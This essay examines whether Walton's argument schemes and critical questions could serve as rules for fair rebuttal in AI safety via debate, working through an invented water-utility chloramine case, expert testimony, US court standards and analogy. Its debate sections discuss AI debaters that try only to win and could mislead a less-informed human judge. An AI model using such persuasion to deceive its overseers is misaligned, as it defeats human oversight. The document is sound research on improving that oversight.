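# Argument schemes and critical questions as rules for rebuttal in AI debate

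## Argument schemes, critical questions and debate before a judge

An argument scheme is a named pattern of everyday reasoning, such as argument from expert opinion or argument from analogy, with slots for its premises and its conclusion. Most schemes come with a set of standard "critical questions", each of which asks about one way an argument of that form can fail. Philosophers and teachers of informal logic developed schemes and critical questions to help analyse ordinary arguments, and computer scientists later used them in software that models legal reasoning or searches texts for arguments. AI debate comes from AI safety research. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, who may know less than either of them, and the judge picks the winner. Such a debate needs some understanding of what counts as a fair challenge to an argument. Critical questions look like a ready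 stock of fair challenges, but whether they would work as such in AI debate is an open question.

### The chemist's word

The following example, including its chemistry, is invented. A town's water utility disinfects with chlorine, and its board must decide whether to switch now to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia. The manager who wants the switch gives three reasons: the utility's chemist says chloramine is safe for the town's water, a neighbouring town made the same change two years ago and had no trouble, and the switch would reduce the unwanted by-products that chlorine leaves behind. Nobody has mentioned that the older streets still have lead pipes. A mineral crust inside those pipes keeps lead out of the water, and chloramine would break the crust down. The chemist specialises in disinfection and has never worked on pipes, and the neighbouring town has no lead pipes.

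"The chemist says so" does not prove that the water is safe. A proof rules out true premises with a false conclusion, but here the chemist can be a competent and honest expert who said exactly what the manager reports, and the water can still carry lead into kitchens. For this reason, logic textbooks long classed arguments from expert opinion as fallacious appeals to authority, as Walton, Reed and Macagno point out in *Argumentation Schemes* (2008). They reply that practical life could not go on without such arguments, and that courts rely on ballistics and DNA experts every day. The board member cannot redo the chemistry herself, so if she rejected every expert's word as a fallacy, she would have to vote on a hunch.

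The chemist's word is a defeasible reason, meaning that it supports the conclusion for now but further information can defeat it. Calling an argument defeasible describes the kind of support it gives, not how strong that support is. Walton and colleagues allow that such an argument may be weak on its own and still strong enough to act on, provided that its premises are acceptable and that whoever relies on it stays ready to retract the conclusion. This is often the best support available to a board that must vote before all the evidence is in.

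### What a scheme contains

Most of the schemes that matter here share one skeleton. Write P₁ to Pₙ for the premises, with the slots filled in for the case at hand, and C for the conclusion:

- P₁, …, Pₙ hold in this case.
- If P₁, …, Pₙ hold, then presumably C.
- So, presumably, C.

People often leave the middle line unstated. Walton and Reed (2002), in *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions*, write it out for expert opinion and call the resulting form defeasible modus ponens. In ordinary modus ponens ("if A then B; A; therefore B"), anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion, whatever they learn later. The defeasible version allows new information to defeat the conclusion even when the premises still hold. Their example is a pair of hikers in Banff who see what look like bear tracks and conclude that a bear has passed. Tracks of that sort generally do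 mean a bear. If the hikers learn that pranksters planted these ones, they should drop the conclusion, although the generalisation and the observation about the tracks are both still true.

Argument schemes share a skeleton, but each ties it to some relation in the subject matter, such as sign, cause, likeness or authority. Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017), in *Argumentation Schemes. History, Classifications, and Computational Applications*, use an example from Aristotle to show that one relation can support several ways of reasoning. Fever causes fast breathing. From this causal link one can argue that a man with a fever must have been breathing fast, that a man who was not breathing fast had no fever, or that a man who is breathing fast may have a fever. The last argument is weaker, since running upstairs also causes fast breathing. The catalogued schemes record the most common pairings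 of a relation with a way of reasoning from it, so the word "cause" in an argument does not settle which scheme the arguer is using or which objections apply.

An entry in the standard catalogue gives a scheme's name, its premises and conclusion with letters for the slots, normally its critical questions, and the place in the scholarly literature from which the scheme comes. One of the shortest is argument from position to know, which Walton, in *Argumentation Schemes & Their Application in Argument Mining*, illustrates with a visitor who asks a passer-by the way to City Hall. Slightly reworded, the entry runs:

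- Premise: source *a* is well placed to know about subject S, to which statement A belongs.
- Premise: *a* asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: presumably, A is true.
- Critical questions: Is *a* really in a position to know whether A is true? Is *a* honest and reliable? Did *a* in fact assert A?

For the visitor, *a* is the passer-by, S is the layout of the city, and A is the statement that City Hall is twelve blocks to the east. Two of the questions are about the premises. The question about honesty raises a point that neither premise mentions, so a visitor who accepted both premises might never have considered it.

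Much of the list's practical value is that it helps people find the right question. People tend to defer to experts and can struggle to think of what to ask, so Walton and Reed compare the list to a memory aid that a doubter runs down until a question fits the doubt. Macagno and colleagues add that a critic with no counter-argument ready can use the questions as clues to where one might lie. The questions are a real help to a layperson on a water board who feels vaguely uneasy but knows no chemistry.

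The critical questions also govern how an exchange proceeds. When a proponent puts forward an argument that fits a scheme, a respondent who accepts the premises must either provisionally accept the conclusion or ask one of the scheme's critical questions. If she asks one, the argument lapses unless the proponent answers it adequately. Which side must then produce evidence depends on the question. Without this exchange, an argument that falls short of proof would not commit anyone to its conclusion.

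### From Aristotle's topics to the catalogue of 2008

The idea of argument schemes goes back to Aristotle, whose *Topics* and *Rhetoric* list *topoi*, literally "places", where a speaker could look for arguments. Macagno and colleagues describe a topos as a general principle, often of the form "if P, then Q", that licenses the step from premise to conclusion. One of their examples, the topos from the more, is that if being more A is being more B, then A is B. For instance, doing a greater injustice is a greater evil, so doing injustice is an evil. Aristotle also had specific topoi that held within a discipline such as ethics or medicine. A later example from law, the presumption that a person who acts intends the natural consequences of the act, is close to a modern scheme. But most of the *Topics* concerns relations between concepts, such as definition and genus, and apart from a few cases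 like analogy, its entries do not much resemble modern schemes.

Medieval logicians continued the tradition. It faded in the Enlightenment, when people came to see rational thinking as deduction plus the kind of inductive reasoning that suits games of chance. Arguments like "The chemist says so" fit neither category, so for a long time they had no respectable place in logic.

Two works revived the subject. Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca published *The New Rhetoric* in French in 1958 and in English in 1969. They listed many of what they called argumentative schemes, describing them in prose without a formal structure. Arthur Hastings was more systematic in his 1963 doctoral thesis at Northwestern University, which few people noticed for years. He set out the premises and conclusion of each type of argument and made one premise a warrant, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term for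 the general rule that connects the evidence to the claim. He also gave each type its own critical questions. *Annotating Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) traces the current understanding of a scheme to Hastings and to an early handbook of argumentation theory, although *The New Rhetoric* had a similar notion first.

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who had spent much of his career studying fallacies, adopted Hastings's format in a 1996 book. He had developed his schemes partly in the classroom, from arguments that he and his students found in news magazines and logic textbooks. In 2008, he, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno collected the schemes from across the literature in one compendium, which most later work uses.

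Counts of the schemes in the book vary. Its introduction gives sixty-five, while Lawrence, Visser and colleagues (2020), in *A Decision Tree for Annotating Argumentation Scheme Corpora*, work with the "main 60". Walton himself later counted ninety-six, but noted that the total depends on how one classifies the subtypes. That explains most of the difference. In *A User's Compendium of Schemes*, the book's catalogue chapter cited under its online date, Walton, Reed and Macagno (2012) say that many schemes have subtypes and that they have generally not listed them all. The exceptions are argument from popular opinion and the *ad hominem* argument, which attacks the arguer in order to attack the argument. Both get a fairly full set of subtypes. Counting only the main patterns gives about sixty schemes, and adding the subtypes listed in the book gives ninety-six. Counts for the 1996 book also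 vary, though by less. Walton, alone or with co-authors, has variously credited it with twenty-five, twenty-six and twenty-nine schemes.

None of this matters much to a teacher, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to turn the catalogue into rules, because whether a subtype has its own critical questions can depend on whether it has its own entry. Visser and colleagues call the known set of schemes a work in progress and warn against treating it as complete. Rival catalogues start from quite different principles.

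### A debate between two models

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose debate to address a problem with training AI systems on human judgement. They observe that people can train a system by showing it what to do or, where the task is too hard for them, by rating what it does. Rating fails when an answer has flaws too subtle for the rater to see. One could also train a system to point out flaws, but an alleged flaw may itself be bogus, so somebody has to point that out, and so on. Debate continues this exchange of objections until it reaches something a person can judge.

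Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, and each agent tries only to win. The agents choose their own answers, and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading at any point before Bob's last reply could have chosen the wrong answer.

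This exchange is one path, from root to leaf, through a tree of all the statements the two could have made and all the possible replies to each. The full reason for the right answer is the whole tree, which no human could read. A single path is still informative because each side picks, at every turn, the reply that hurts the other most. If Bob's answer survives the best attack Alice can find, the attacks she passed over would presumably have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell which of two opening moves is better but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in such a game, a claim they state outright and treat as a matter for experiment.

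They also give a mathematical analogy, in which a fast algorithm H replaces the human judge. Fast means that H's running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question *q*. Alone, H can settle only questions in P, the class that fast algorithms can settle. If one agent supplies evidence *x* for H to check, the condition for "yes" becomes ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*), meaning that H accepts some *x*. This gives the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with any *y*, the condition becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*), so the first agent wins only if there is some *x* that H accepts whatever the reply. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE is widely believed to be far larger than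 NP.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can settle a debate. Alice states how many primes there are below some very large number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice splits that half, Bob picks again, and after a modest number of rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Before that test, the judge only has to add and subtract.

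Later theoretical work has remained formal. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) object that the original set-up requires the honest debater to simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps, and they design protocols that need only a polynomial number. Research continued in 2026 with *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

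In the prime-counting game, Bob has two possible challenges, "lower half" and "upper half", and arithmetic guarantees that if Alice is wrong, one of them will lead to the error. A debate about drinking water has no such guarantee. Suppose two models debate the chloramine question before a member of the water board, and "switch now" is the wrong answer. The fault could lie in a premise, in the step from the chemist's word to the conclusion, or in something neither side has raised. The challenger might use its turns to ask whether the chemist has a friend at the chloramine supplier, and the debate would then follow that branch and end without a word about pipes. According to the argument from the tree, a strong enough challenger would not waste its turns like this, which is some reassurance if the challenger is that strong.

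The judge also has little guidance. Irving and colleagues offer a sample instruction that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". To keep debates short, they also want a debater to win by finding a single flaw in any one of an opponent's arguments. They concede that human judges may find this unnatural, and that the rule is tricky to apply when a case adds up many pieces of weak evidence. For such cases they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. Defeasible arguments in general raise the same difficulty. "Experts are sometimes wrong" is true, and it applies to the chemist. If it counts as a flaw, no argument from expert opinion can ever win. If only a proven error counts, a challenger who has noticed the lead pipes cannot win by pointing them out until they can show what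 chloramine would do to them.

Judges also differ from one another. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion, and they suggest possible remedies such as majority votes, better instructions and training. Their one experiment, in which software guessed handwritten digits from a few revealed pixels, had no human judge and no verbal arguments. On the water board, a member who trusts the utility and a member who dislikes chemicals could read the same transcript and vote opposite ways, each sure that they had identified the most useful true statement.

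Schemes might help here in two ways, the first of which concerns the debaters. If every argument were labelled with its scheme, the scheme's critical questions could determine which challenges are legitimate. Once the manager's side has presented the chemist's word as an argument from expert opinion, the challenger may ask whether safety in this town's pipes falls within the chemist's field, but gets no credit for merely pointing out that experts make mistakes. The main worry is that the list of questions may omit the objection that matters, or that it has no definite end, since Walton and Reed could not say when a respondent whose standard questions have all been answered must stop asking more specific ones.

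The other hope is that two board members judging from the same transcript and the same short list of questions would at least check the same things, whatever they think of chemists. The main worry is that people may not see the same scheme in the same argument. In the study by Lawrence and colleagues, for example, one of the two annotators took Hillary Clinton's case for taxing the wealthy as reasoning from goals, and the other took it as an argument from values.

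## Argument from expert opinion and its six questions

To show what the scheme for expert opinion can do for the water board, we can make the chemist's claim more exact. Suppose she specialises in disinfection by-products and has written in a memo that the switch will not raise lead at the tap. The manager passes this on as another point in favour of chloramine. The chemist is honest and good at her job, but she is wrong because the older streets have lead pipes.

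### The premises and the questions

Walton first published the scheme in 1989 and has reworded it several times since. Walton (2014), in *On a razor's edge*, sets the versions side by side. The original, lightly reworded, runs:

- Premise: E is an expert in domain D.
- Premise: E asserts that A is known to be true.
- Premise: A lies within D.
- Conclusion: A may plausibly be taken as true.

The 2008 catalogue combines the third premise with the first, so that E is "an expert in subject domain S containing proposition A". This is tidier, but it makes the chemist's mistake in the water board example harder to spot. The older version has a separate premise about the domain, which is false here because lead at the tap does not lie within the study of by-products. In the newer version, the false part comes at the end of a premise whose main clause is true, and a board member who knows that the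 chemist is an expert may accept the whole premise. Carneades, a computer model of argument that Walton helped to develop, lists the domain premise separately again, and a debate that labelled its arguments would benefit from doing the same.

The scheme has six critical questions, worded below much as they are in the 2008 catalogue. The sample answers draw partly on the twenty-one narrower sub-questions that Walton (2007) lists under them in *Visualization tools, argumentation schemes and expert opinion evidence in law*.

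| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is E as an expert? | A named person with qualifications and a record that anyone can look up | "Scientists say", or a name known only from television |
| Field: is E an expert in the field to which A belongs? | E has trained or worked in exactly that field | E works in a neighbouring field and the arguer treats the two as one |
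| Opinion: what did E assert that implies A? | E's own words, with their source | A paraphrase from memory, or a quotation without its qualifications |
| Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable? | E has no stake in the matter and a history of honest, careful work | E profits if people believe A, or has lied before |
| Consistency: does A agree with what other experts assert? | Others in the field accept A, or E can explain why they do not | Most of the field rejects A and E has no reply |
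| Backup evidence: does E's assertion rest on evidence? | E can name the findings behind A and deal with contrary ones | E has a hunch, or nobody could ever test A |

### Questioning the chemist

The manager has good answers to most of these questions. The chemist has a doctorate, a licence, fifteen years at the utility and a list of publications. The manager has the chemist's memo, which contains the sentence about lead word for word. The chemist draws the same salary whichever way the board votes, and nobody has ever caught her in a lie or a careless report.

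The manager can also name two other specialists in by-products who agree with her, but their agreement is worth very little because they have never worked on pipes either. A corrosion engineer would disagree, but whether that disagreement counts depends on the wording of the question. The 2008 version is about "other experts" in general. In a version that Walton drafted for legal use, the argument fails if the claim is inconsistent with what other experts in D say, and the manager has given D as disinfection by-products. Read strictly, that wording excludes the corrosion engineer.

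The chemist also has evidence, because she ran a year of laboratory tests on water treated with chloramine and found no lead. If asked only whether her assertion is based on evidence, she can truthfully say yes. One sub-question is what evidence the expert used to reach her opinion, and a full answer would reveal that she took every sample at the plant, before the water reached any pipes. The backup-evidence question can therefore expose the mistake if the person asking it understands why the sampling point matters.

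The field question is easier to ask. The chemist studies what a disinfectant forms in the water, while lead coming off pipe walls is a matter for corrosion specialists. Walton provides a sub-question for such near misses: if E's field is only closely related to the one cited, how close are the two? Here they are close enough that people in both might call themselves water chemists, but the chemist has never had to examine a pipe. A board member who knows no chemistry can ask her whether she has ever worked on what water does to pipes, and understand the answer. Once she says no, her sentence about lead no longer supports the manager's case.

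The manager could still argue that the relevant field is "water chemistry", which includes the chemist, and no sub-question settles how close an expert's field must be to the subject. The field question removes one reason for thinking that lead will not rise, but it doesn't establish whether lead will rise. For that, the board would need to consult a corrosion specialist, who would presumably ask about the pipes.

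The case is also a reason not to score an argument by counting good answers. According to *On a razor's edge*, an argument from expert opinion gets stronger as its proponent answers more of the questions. A judge who applied this as a tally would give the chemist five out of six and comfortably pass her. But her one bad answer also undermines some of the good ones, since her publications and the colleagues who agree with her all belong to the wrong field.

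### Wagemans's reconstruction

In 2011 the argumentation theorist Jean Wagemans called Walton's questions useful but unsystematic. Some have no clear place in the scheme. Trustworthiness, consistency and backup evidence all bear on the step from the expert's word to the conclusion. The opinion question seems to concern two premises at once. The expertise and field questions both test the premise about E's expertise, but it is hard to tell which part each one tests. The questions also call for different kinds of answer. Four take a yes or a no. "How credible is E?" calls for a degree, and "What did E assert?" calls for a whole statement, so it is unclear when either answer is good enough. The backup-evidence question is about whether evidence exists, though its quality matters at least as much, as with the chemist's samples from the plant.

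His own version starts from pragma-dialectics, a school of argumentation theory that studies argument as a discussion under rules. It treats an appeal to an expert as an argument from a sign. One can argue that Daniel worries about costs because he is American, on the ground that worrying about costs is characteristic of Americans. In the same way, one can argue that an opinion is acceptable because an expert asserts it, on the ground that an expert's assertion is a sign of acceptability. This leaves a single critical question: is the assertion of this expert really such a sign? Walton's questions return as places where the arguer may need to supply support:

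- Expert E asserts opinion O.
  - E is an expert in the relevant field.
  - A source proves that E asserted O.
- E's asserting O makes O acceptable.
  - E is personally reliable.
  - E is able to provide further evidence for O.
  - O is consistent with what other experts in the field assert.

Now every question has a place, and a reader can see whether a challenge concerns what the expert said or what follows from it. Wagemans does not claim that the second group is complete. But he merges the expertise and field questions into one line, and the difference between them is the whole difficulty in the water case. One could also argue that he has put the line in the wrong group. The chemist is an expert and did assert that lead would not rise, but her assertion fails as a sign because it indicates little about a subject she has never studied.

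Walton reports a different kind of objection from Bart Verheij, who works on computer models of legal argument. Verheij holds that a question that merely restates a premise is redundant, since any argument needs true premises, and the field question can look redundant in this way. He is right for a computer that checks every premise, but when a board is about to accept the premise without checking it, that question is the one most worth asking.

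### Experts who disagree, experts for hire and experts misquoted

When two qualified experts contradict each other, the consistency question can be raised against both. If disagreement alone were enough to defeat an argument, both arguments would fail. In Carneades, the two stay deadlocked until something else breaks the tie, such as evidence that one expert has lied in the past, or the standard of proof. Under the default standard, the strongest argument for a claim must outweigh the strongest argument against it, so a tie counts against the person making the claim. If the arguments from the chemist and a corrosion engineer carried equal weight, the manager would have failed to establish that lead will not rise.

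The real example in *On a razor's edge* is the Getty kouros, a statue of a standing youth that the J. Paul Getty Museum in California bought in 1985 for seven million dollars. It is either ancient Greek or a modern forgery, and the museum's label gives both possibilities. One geologist estimated a 90 per cent probability that the marble came from the island of Thasos. Another, Stanley Margolis, found that magnesium had leached out of the surface, which he thought could happen only over many centuries. But a letter about the statue's earlier ownership was dated 1952 and had a postcode that did not exist until 1972. In the 1990s, a marine chemist, Miriam Kastner, produced the same change in the stone in a laboratory.

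Kastner's result removed a premise of Margolis's argument, the claim that only centuries could produce such a surface, and his own earlier findings supported her. The statue might still be genuine. The progress came from asking what each opinion rested on, and comparing credentials would have achieved nothing. When two experts disagree, the water board should likewise find the narrowest factual claim on which they differ and ask what each has measured.

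With a paid expert, the board faces the opposite danger of asking a fair question and concluding too much from the answer. Suppose a firm that replaces lead pipes hires a corrosion engineer, who correctly warns the board that chloramine will raise lead levels in the water. The firm stands to make a lot of money if the board believes her. Lawyers call such witnesses hired guns. According to a legal treatise Walton cites, pure hired guns may be rare in court, and the subtler problem is selective evidence and testimony shaded towards the paying side. The board therefore has good reason to give her unsupported word less weight. But her fee is not evidence that the water is safe, and if the board dismissed her because of it, it would reject the only accurate warning it had received. The board should ask for her measurements and have someone without a stake check them.

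When an expert is misquoted, the fault lies with whoever passes on the opinion. If the chemist's memo instead says that the switch will not raise lead "in water leaving the plant", and the manager reports this as "at the tap", the field question reveals no problem, because the chemist is competent to speak about water at the plant. The problem shows up under the opinion question, whose sub-questions are whether the arguer has quoted the expert or inferred what she meant, and whether the report leaves out an important qualification. Walton's legal version similarly separates the expert's sentence from the statement that someone draws from it, and adds a premise that the second is a reasonable interpretation of the first. Even a word-for-word quotation can mislead if the speaker takes it out of context. The opinion question is often the easiest of the six for a layperson to settle, since it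 only requires reading the memo.

### The tests in American courts

American courts have long struggled with expert opinion. Judges and jurors need experts for matters they cannot judge alone, but if they simply defer, the experts decide the trial. Godden and Walton (2006), in *Argument from Expert Opinion as Legal Evidence*, trace the tests for whether a jury may hear such evidence and argue that these tests are best understood as critical questions.

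Courts at first accepted anyone successful in an occupation as an expert, which could not separate astrophysics from astrology. Then in 1923, in *Frye*, a federal court refused to admit the results of an early lie detector based on blood pressure, because the theory behind it had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. This standard amounts to asking only the consistency question. It can exclude a sound method that is too new to be widely accepted, and admit an old one that everyone accepts but nobody has examined. The court must also decide which field's acceptance counts, the same problem the water board had with the chemist's agreeable colleagues.

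Congress adopted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975, with relevance and, implicitly, reliability as the standard. In *Daubert* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for checking both. It suggested that they consider whether the expert's theory or technique had been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate was, and whether it was generally accepted. In *Kumho Tire* (1999), the Court extended the duty to experts of every kind, including those whose skill comes purely from experience, and gave the example of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff.

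The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) now requires whoever calls an expert to show that four conditions are more likely than not met: the expert's knowledge will help the court, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Before the amendment, the last condition was that the expert "has reliably applied" the methods, as a marked-up text from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces shows. The advisory committee spent six years on the change, according to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* by Capra (2024), the committee's reporter.

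Much of this matches Walton's list. Courts ask about an expert's qualifications, the facts behind the opinion and its standing among other experts. But none of the six main questions directly covers whether the expert's method is reliable, or whether the expert has applied it properly to the case at hand. The chemist would struggle on the second point, because her tests are a sound way to study treated water but she has used them to answer a question about taps. In *Joiner* (1997) the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data, as there is in her case.

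Walton turns the courts' tests into eleven further questions, on matters such as error rates, alternative explanations and whether the expert formed the opinion specially for the trial. With the original six and their sub-questions, this makes thirty-eight, some of them overlapping, which is more than any lay board will get through.

Any short list should include the question, one of the eleven, of whether the field is known to reach reliable results for this type of opinion. Without it, an expert in a field that performs no better than chance could give tolerable answers to all six questions. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argued in 2013 that appeals to experts are inherently weak, citing studies in which experts did only slightly better than chance. *On a razor's edge* replies that he considered only the bare form "E says A, therefore A", without the other premises and the questions, and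 that the scheme's conditional is not a statistical one. The first point is fair. The second is less reassuring, because a board about to rely on a forecast will want to know whether such forecasts usually come true, even if the scheme's conditional is not statistical.

Courts decide whether to admit an expert's opinion before deciding how much it is worth. To have the opinion admitted, the side calling the expert has to show that it is reliable, which is a lower standard than showing that it is correct. According to the committee notes in the U.S. Code, contradictory opinions may both be admitted. The other side can then cross-examine the expert and bring its own evidence, and the jury decides how much the opinion is worth. In a debate before a water board, one judge makes both decisions with one set of questions. Without the separation that court procedure provides, she could easily slip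 from "the manager has answered everything" to "the chemist is right".

Trial judges work from the same published criteria, but they choose which factors to consider and how to apply them. Godden and Walton note that this discretion has led to contradictory findings from one court to the next. If trained judges differ this way, a list of questions may not make lay judges consistent either.

### What is left of the expert's word

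In Carneades, the proponent must answer the backup-evidence question whenever the challenger asks it, even if the challenger offers no ground for doubt. Asking takes almost no effort, so in a contest challengers would ask it every time. If a good answer must let the board judge the evidence for itself, the question undermines the whole idea of relying on an expert, because a board that can follow the evidence no longer needs the chemist's opinion, and one that can't follow it could never be helped by any expert. If "yes, she ran tests" is a good enough answer, the question is a formality, and the samples from the plant go unchallenged.

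A workable standard lies between the two. Wagemans requires only that the expert be able to provide further evidence, so the board can still trust her reading of it. Under the committee notes to Rule 702, experts who rely mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to their conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. The perfume tester could hardly lay out the evidence for a single sniff, but could produce a record of correct identifications in blind tests.

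In the water case, the rule would require the chemist to explain in lay terms what she measured, where, and whether another specialist could check it. The board would still take her word for what the results mean, since it needs an expert for that. But she would have to tell the board that all her samples came from the plant, and someone might then ask why none came from a kitchen tap.

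## Argument from analogy and the test of relevant differences

The manager's second reason does not rely on an expert. A neighbouring town switched to chloramine two years ago and had no trouble, so this town can presumably do the same. Walton (2012), in *Story Similarity in Arguments from Analogy*, takes the basic scheme for such arguments from the 2008 catalogue. Slightly reworded, it runs:

- Similarity premise: generally, case C₁ is similar to case C₂.
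- Base premise: A is true in C₁.
- Conclusion: presumably, A is true in C₂.
- Critical questions: Do C₁ and C₂ differ in ways that would weaken the force of the similarity? Is A the right conclusion to draw about C₁? Is there some other case C₃ that is also similar to C₁, but in which one should draw a different conclusion?

Here C₁ is the neighbouring town, C₂ is the board's own town, and A is the statement that switching to chloramine does no harm.

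The question about C₁ is easy to skip, because people tend to treat the other town's experience as a fact. But "no trouble" could mean that the neighbouring utility tested kitchen taps for two years and found nothing, or merely that nobody complained. Since people can't taste lead in water, a lack of complaints would prove very little. If the neighbour did test its taps and the results were clean, the argument then depends on whether the two towns are alike.

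### Any two towns differ

The manager can point out that both towns draw on the same river, have about the same population and use the same type of treatment plant. A challenger can reply that the neighbour has a newer water tower, a different mayor and more rain. Either side could extend its list indefinitely. Only differences that weaken the similarity are relevant to the critical question, but the scheme does not explain how to recognise them.

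The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) raises two objections to judging an analogy by counting shared properties. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in a further one is 0.9. The first objection is that this ratio depends on how one counts, since "the same river" could be one likeness or a dozen (the same hardness, the same temperature and so on). The second is that the known properties are not a random sample, because people arguing for the analogy pick out likenesses and people arguing against it pick out differences, as two AI debaters would if each were trying to win.

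Some similarities give no support to an argument from analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noted that the relation "has the same colour as" between swans has the same logical properties as the relation "is congruent with" between line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

### What makes a difference relevant

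Better accounts of relevance are based on why the claim holds in the first case. In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse argued that the similarities cited must be causally connected, in the first case, with the feature being inferred. The argument fails if someone shows that an essential cause is missing from the second case. On this account, the material of the pipes is relevant and the age of the water tower is not, because lead gets into tap water from the plumbing.

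Hesse's condition suits forecasts about water, but it is too strict as a general rule. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and suggested that lightning might share a thirteenth, attraction to metal points. He knew of no cause that linked the twelve to the thirteenth, yet he had good reason to run the experiment.

Courts have to decide how to treat a case, so they more often need a shared principle than a shared cause. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill because of a dead snail in her ginger beer. The principle was that a manufacturer must take reasonable care when its product could foreseeably hurt a consumer who has no chance to examine it first. A later court extended this to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse.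 Another court refused to extend it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. Under this principle, the chance to examine the product mattered more than physical likeness, so the lift case was decided like the ginger beer case even though a lift is much more like a crane.

Other accounts try to define similarity without relying on the subject matter. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an analogy as the same system of relations holding between different things. On her earlier theory, the more of this structure two cases share, the better the inference. The Stanford entry gives a counterexample, in which microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that simple life could exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is freezing, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does. But cold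 hinders life, so the analogy better supports life on ancient Mars. A difference can therefore strengthen an argument, so a challenger who points one out must also say whether it helps or hurts the argument.

Walton counts two cases as similar when both fit the same "story scheme", an outline of events with variables in place of the particulars. "A utility changes its disinfectant and people go on drinking the water" fits both towns. If the outline adds that the water runs through lead pipes, it fits only one. Someone still has to decide which details belong in the outline, and that is the same problem as deciding which similarities and differences are relevant.

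The computer scientists Todd Davies and Stuart Russell gave what is probably the clearest definition. Suppose that the feature of interest, Q, depends entirely on certain factors:

Q = F(P₁, …, Pₘ)

If two cases agree on every factor that determines a result, they must agree on the result, even if nobody knows how those factors produce it. Two used cars of the same make, year, mileage, colour, condition and accident history should be worth the same to the same buyer. A difference between cases is relevant only if it is in one of the determining factors. For lead at the tap, these would include the pipes, the crust inside them, the acidity of the water and the disinfectant. However, people rarely have the full list. Researchers test drugs on animals partly because they do not know everything that affects the result, and a water board is in a similar position with lead.

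Paul Bartha's 2010 account is the most useful for a debate because the arguer must first explain how the similarities she cites are connected to the result in the first case. The critic then looks for a reason that connection would fail in the second. A board member can apply this without knowing any chemistry by asking the manager why nothing went wrong in the neighbouring town. If he says that chloramine does not release lead, she can ask whether that town had any lead to release.

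None of these accounts can be applied mechanically. The philosopher John Norton argues that each good analogy depends on particular facts about its subject, which no general formula will replace. Bartha (2020) agrees that analogy has no universal formal schema. A debate can require a challenger to explain why a difference matters, but the judge will need to know something about water and pipes, or get help from someone who does, to assess the explanation.

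### A good challenge and an idle one

A challenger might reply to the manager, "The neighbouring town is smaller, its plant is newer, and it switched in spring, while we would switch in autumn." These differences may all be real, and the list may sound thorough to a tired board member, but the challenge is idle because the challenger has given no reason to think that any of them affects the outcome.

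A good challenger might say, "The neighbouring town has no lead pipes, and our older streets do. Chloramine can break down the crust that keeps lead out of the water. That could not have happened there, so their clean results are no evidence of whether it will happen here." She names one difference, explains how it could lead to harm, and says how it affects the evidence. She disputes the step to the conclusion but can accept both premises in their general form, since the towns are alike in most ways and the neighbour had no trouble.

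To put her last point in terms of probability, let H be the hypothesis that chloramine releases lead from old pipes, and let E be the neighbour's clean results. By Bayes' theorem, learning E multiplies the odds on H by P(E | H) / P(E | not H). In a town without lead pipes, clean results are about equally likely whether H is true or false, so this ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The ratio may not be exactly 1, because solder and brass taps can also contain lead, but clean results from another twenty such towns would still add very little evidence.

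The difference also leaves part of the manager's argument intact, because the neighbour's experience is still decent evidence about the newer streets, which have no lead pipes, and about whether the switch reduces by-products. Walton discusses a similar case, Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 defence of abortion. Thomson imagines a woman who is kidnapped and connected to a sick violinist who needs to use the woman's kidneys for nine months, and argues that the woman may disconnect herself. Some critics reply that the victim did nothing to bring this about, so the analogy covers only pregnancies in which the woman had no choice, as after rape. Even if they are right, the analogy still holds for those pregnancies. A judge should likewise ask how much of the conclusion a difference affects.

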